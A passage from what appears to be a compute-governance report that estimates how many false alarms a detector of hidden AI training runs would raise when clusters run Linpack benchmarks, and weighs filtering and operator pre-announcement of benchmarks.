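These checks take less of the cluster's time than full-system runs do in the high case, but there are thousands of times as many of them. Each check is also far smaller than a full-system run. A full-memory HPL run on a node with eight H100s performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, while Aurora's HPL-MxP run performed nearly ten million times as many.

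### The expected number of false alarms

The expected number of false alarms is the number of runs multiplied by the chance that a run causes one. Suppose a verifier monitors 100 clusters in an ordinary year, with 12 full-system runs on each. The false-positive rate for a whole Linpack run is unknown, so take 3%, close to the rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured for other workloads in short windows:

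```
100 clusters  x  12 runs  x  0.03  =  36 false alarms a year
```

If one of the 100 clusters is hiding a large training run and the detector finds it, the verifier has 37 alarms to investigate, of which one is real. If all 100 clusters are in their first year, with 50 runs each, false alarms rise to 150. In the low case for later years, there are no false alarms because nobody runs the benchmark.

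The average is 36 false alarms a year whether or not the errors are independent, but independence affects how the alarms are spread across clusters. If the errors are independent, about 31 of the 100 clusters would have at least one false alarm during the year. If the detector instead makes the same mistake every time on certain machines, three clusters would have 12 false alarms each. The second case is easier to deal with, since one inspection at a site could explain all its later alarms.

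A detector that judged every node separately would raise far more false alarms, between 3,750 and 195,000 a year from single-node checks on 100 clusters at the same 3% rate. The verifier could avoid nearly all of them by ignoring jobs that use only one node for a few minutes. This filter could fail when an operator checks every node at once, for instance after a shutdown, because the whole cluster is then at full load. Network counters would help in that case because the nodes exchange almost no data.

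To bring the 36 false alarms down to one a year, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08% for full Linpack runs. By a common statistical rule, if a detector makes no error in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. To demonstrate the 0.08% rate, the verifier would need 3,600 full-system runs without a false alarm. Even if every new system on the TOP500 contributed one run, collecting them would take 40 years at the 2025 rate of about 90 new systems a year.

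Asking operators to announce their benchmarks would be much quicker. In the high case, operators would have to send 12 notices per cluster in an ordinary year, and they already have to reserve the whole machine for these runs. The verifier would still have to check that an announced run was Linpack, but would know its start time, matrix size and approximate duration in advance.
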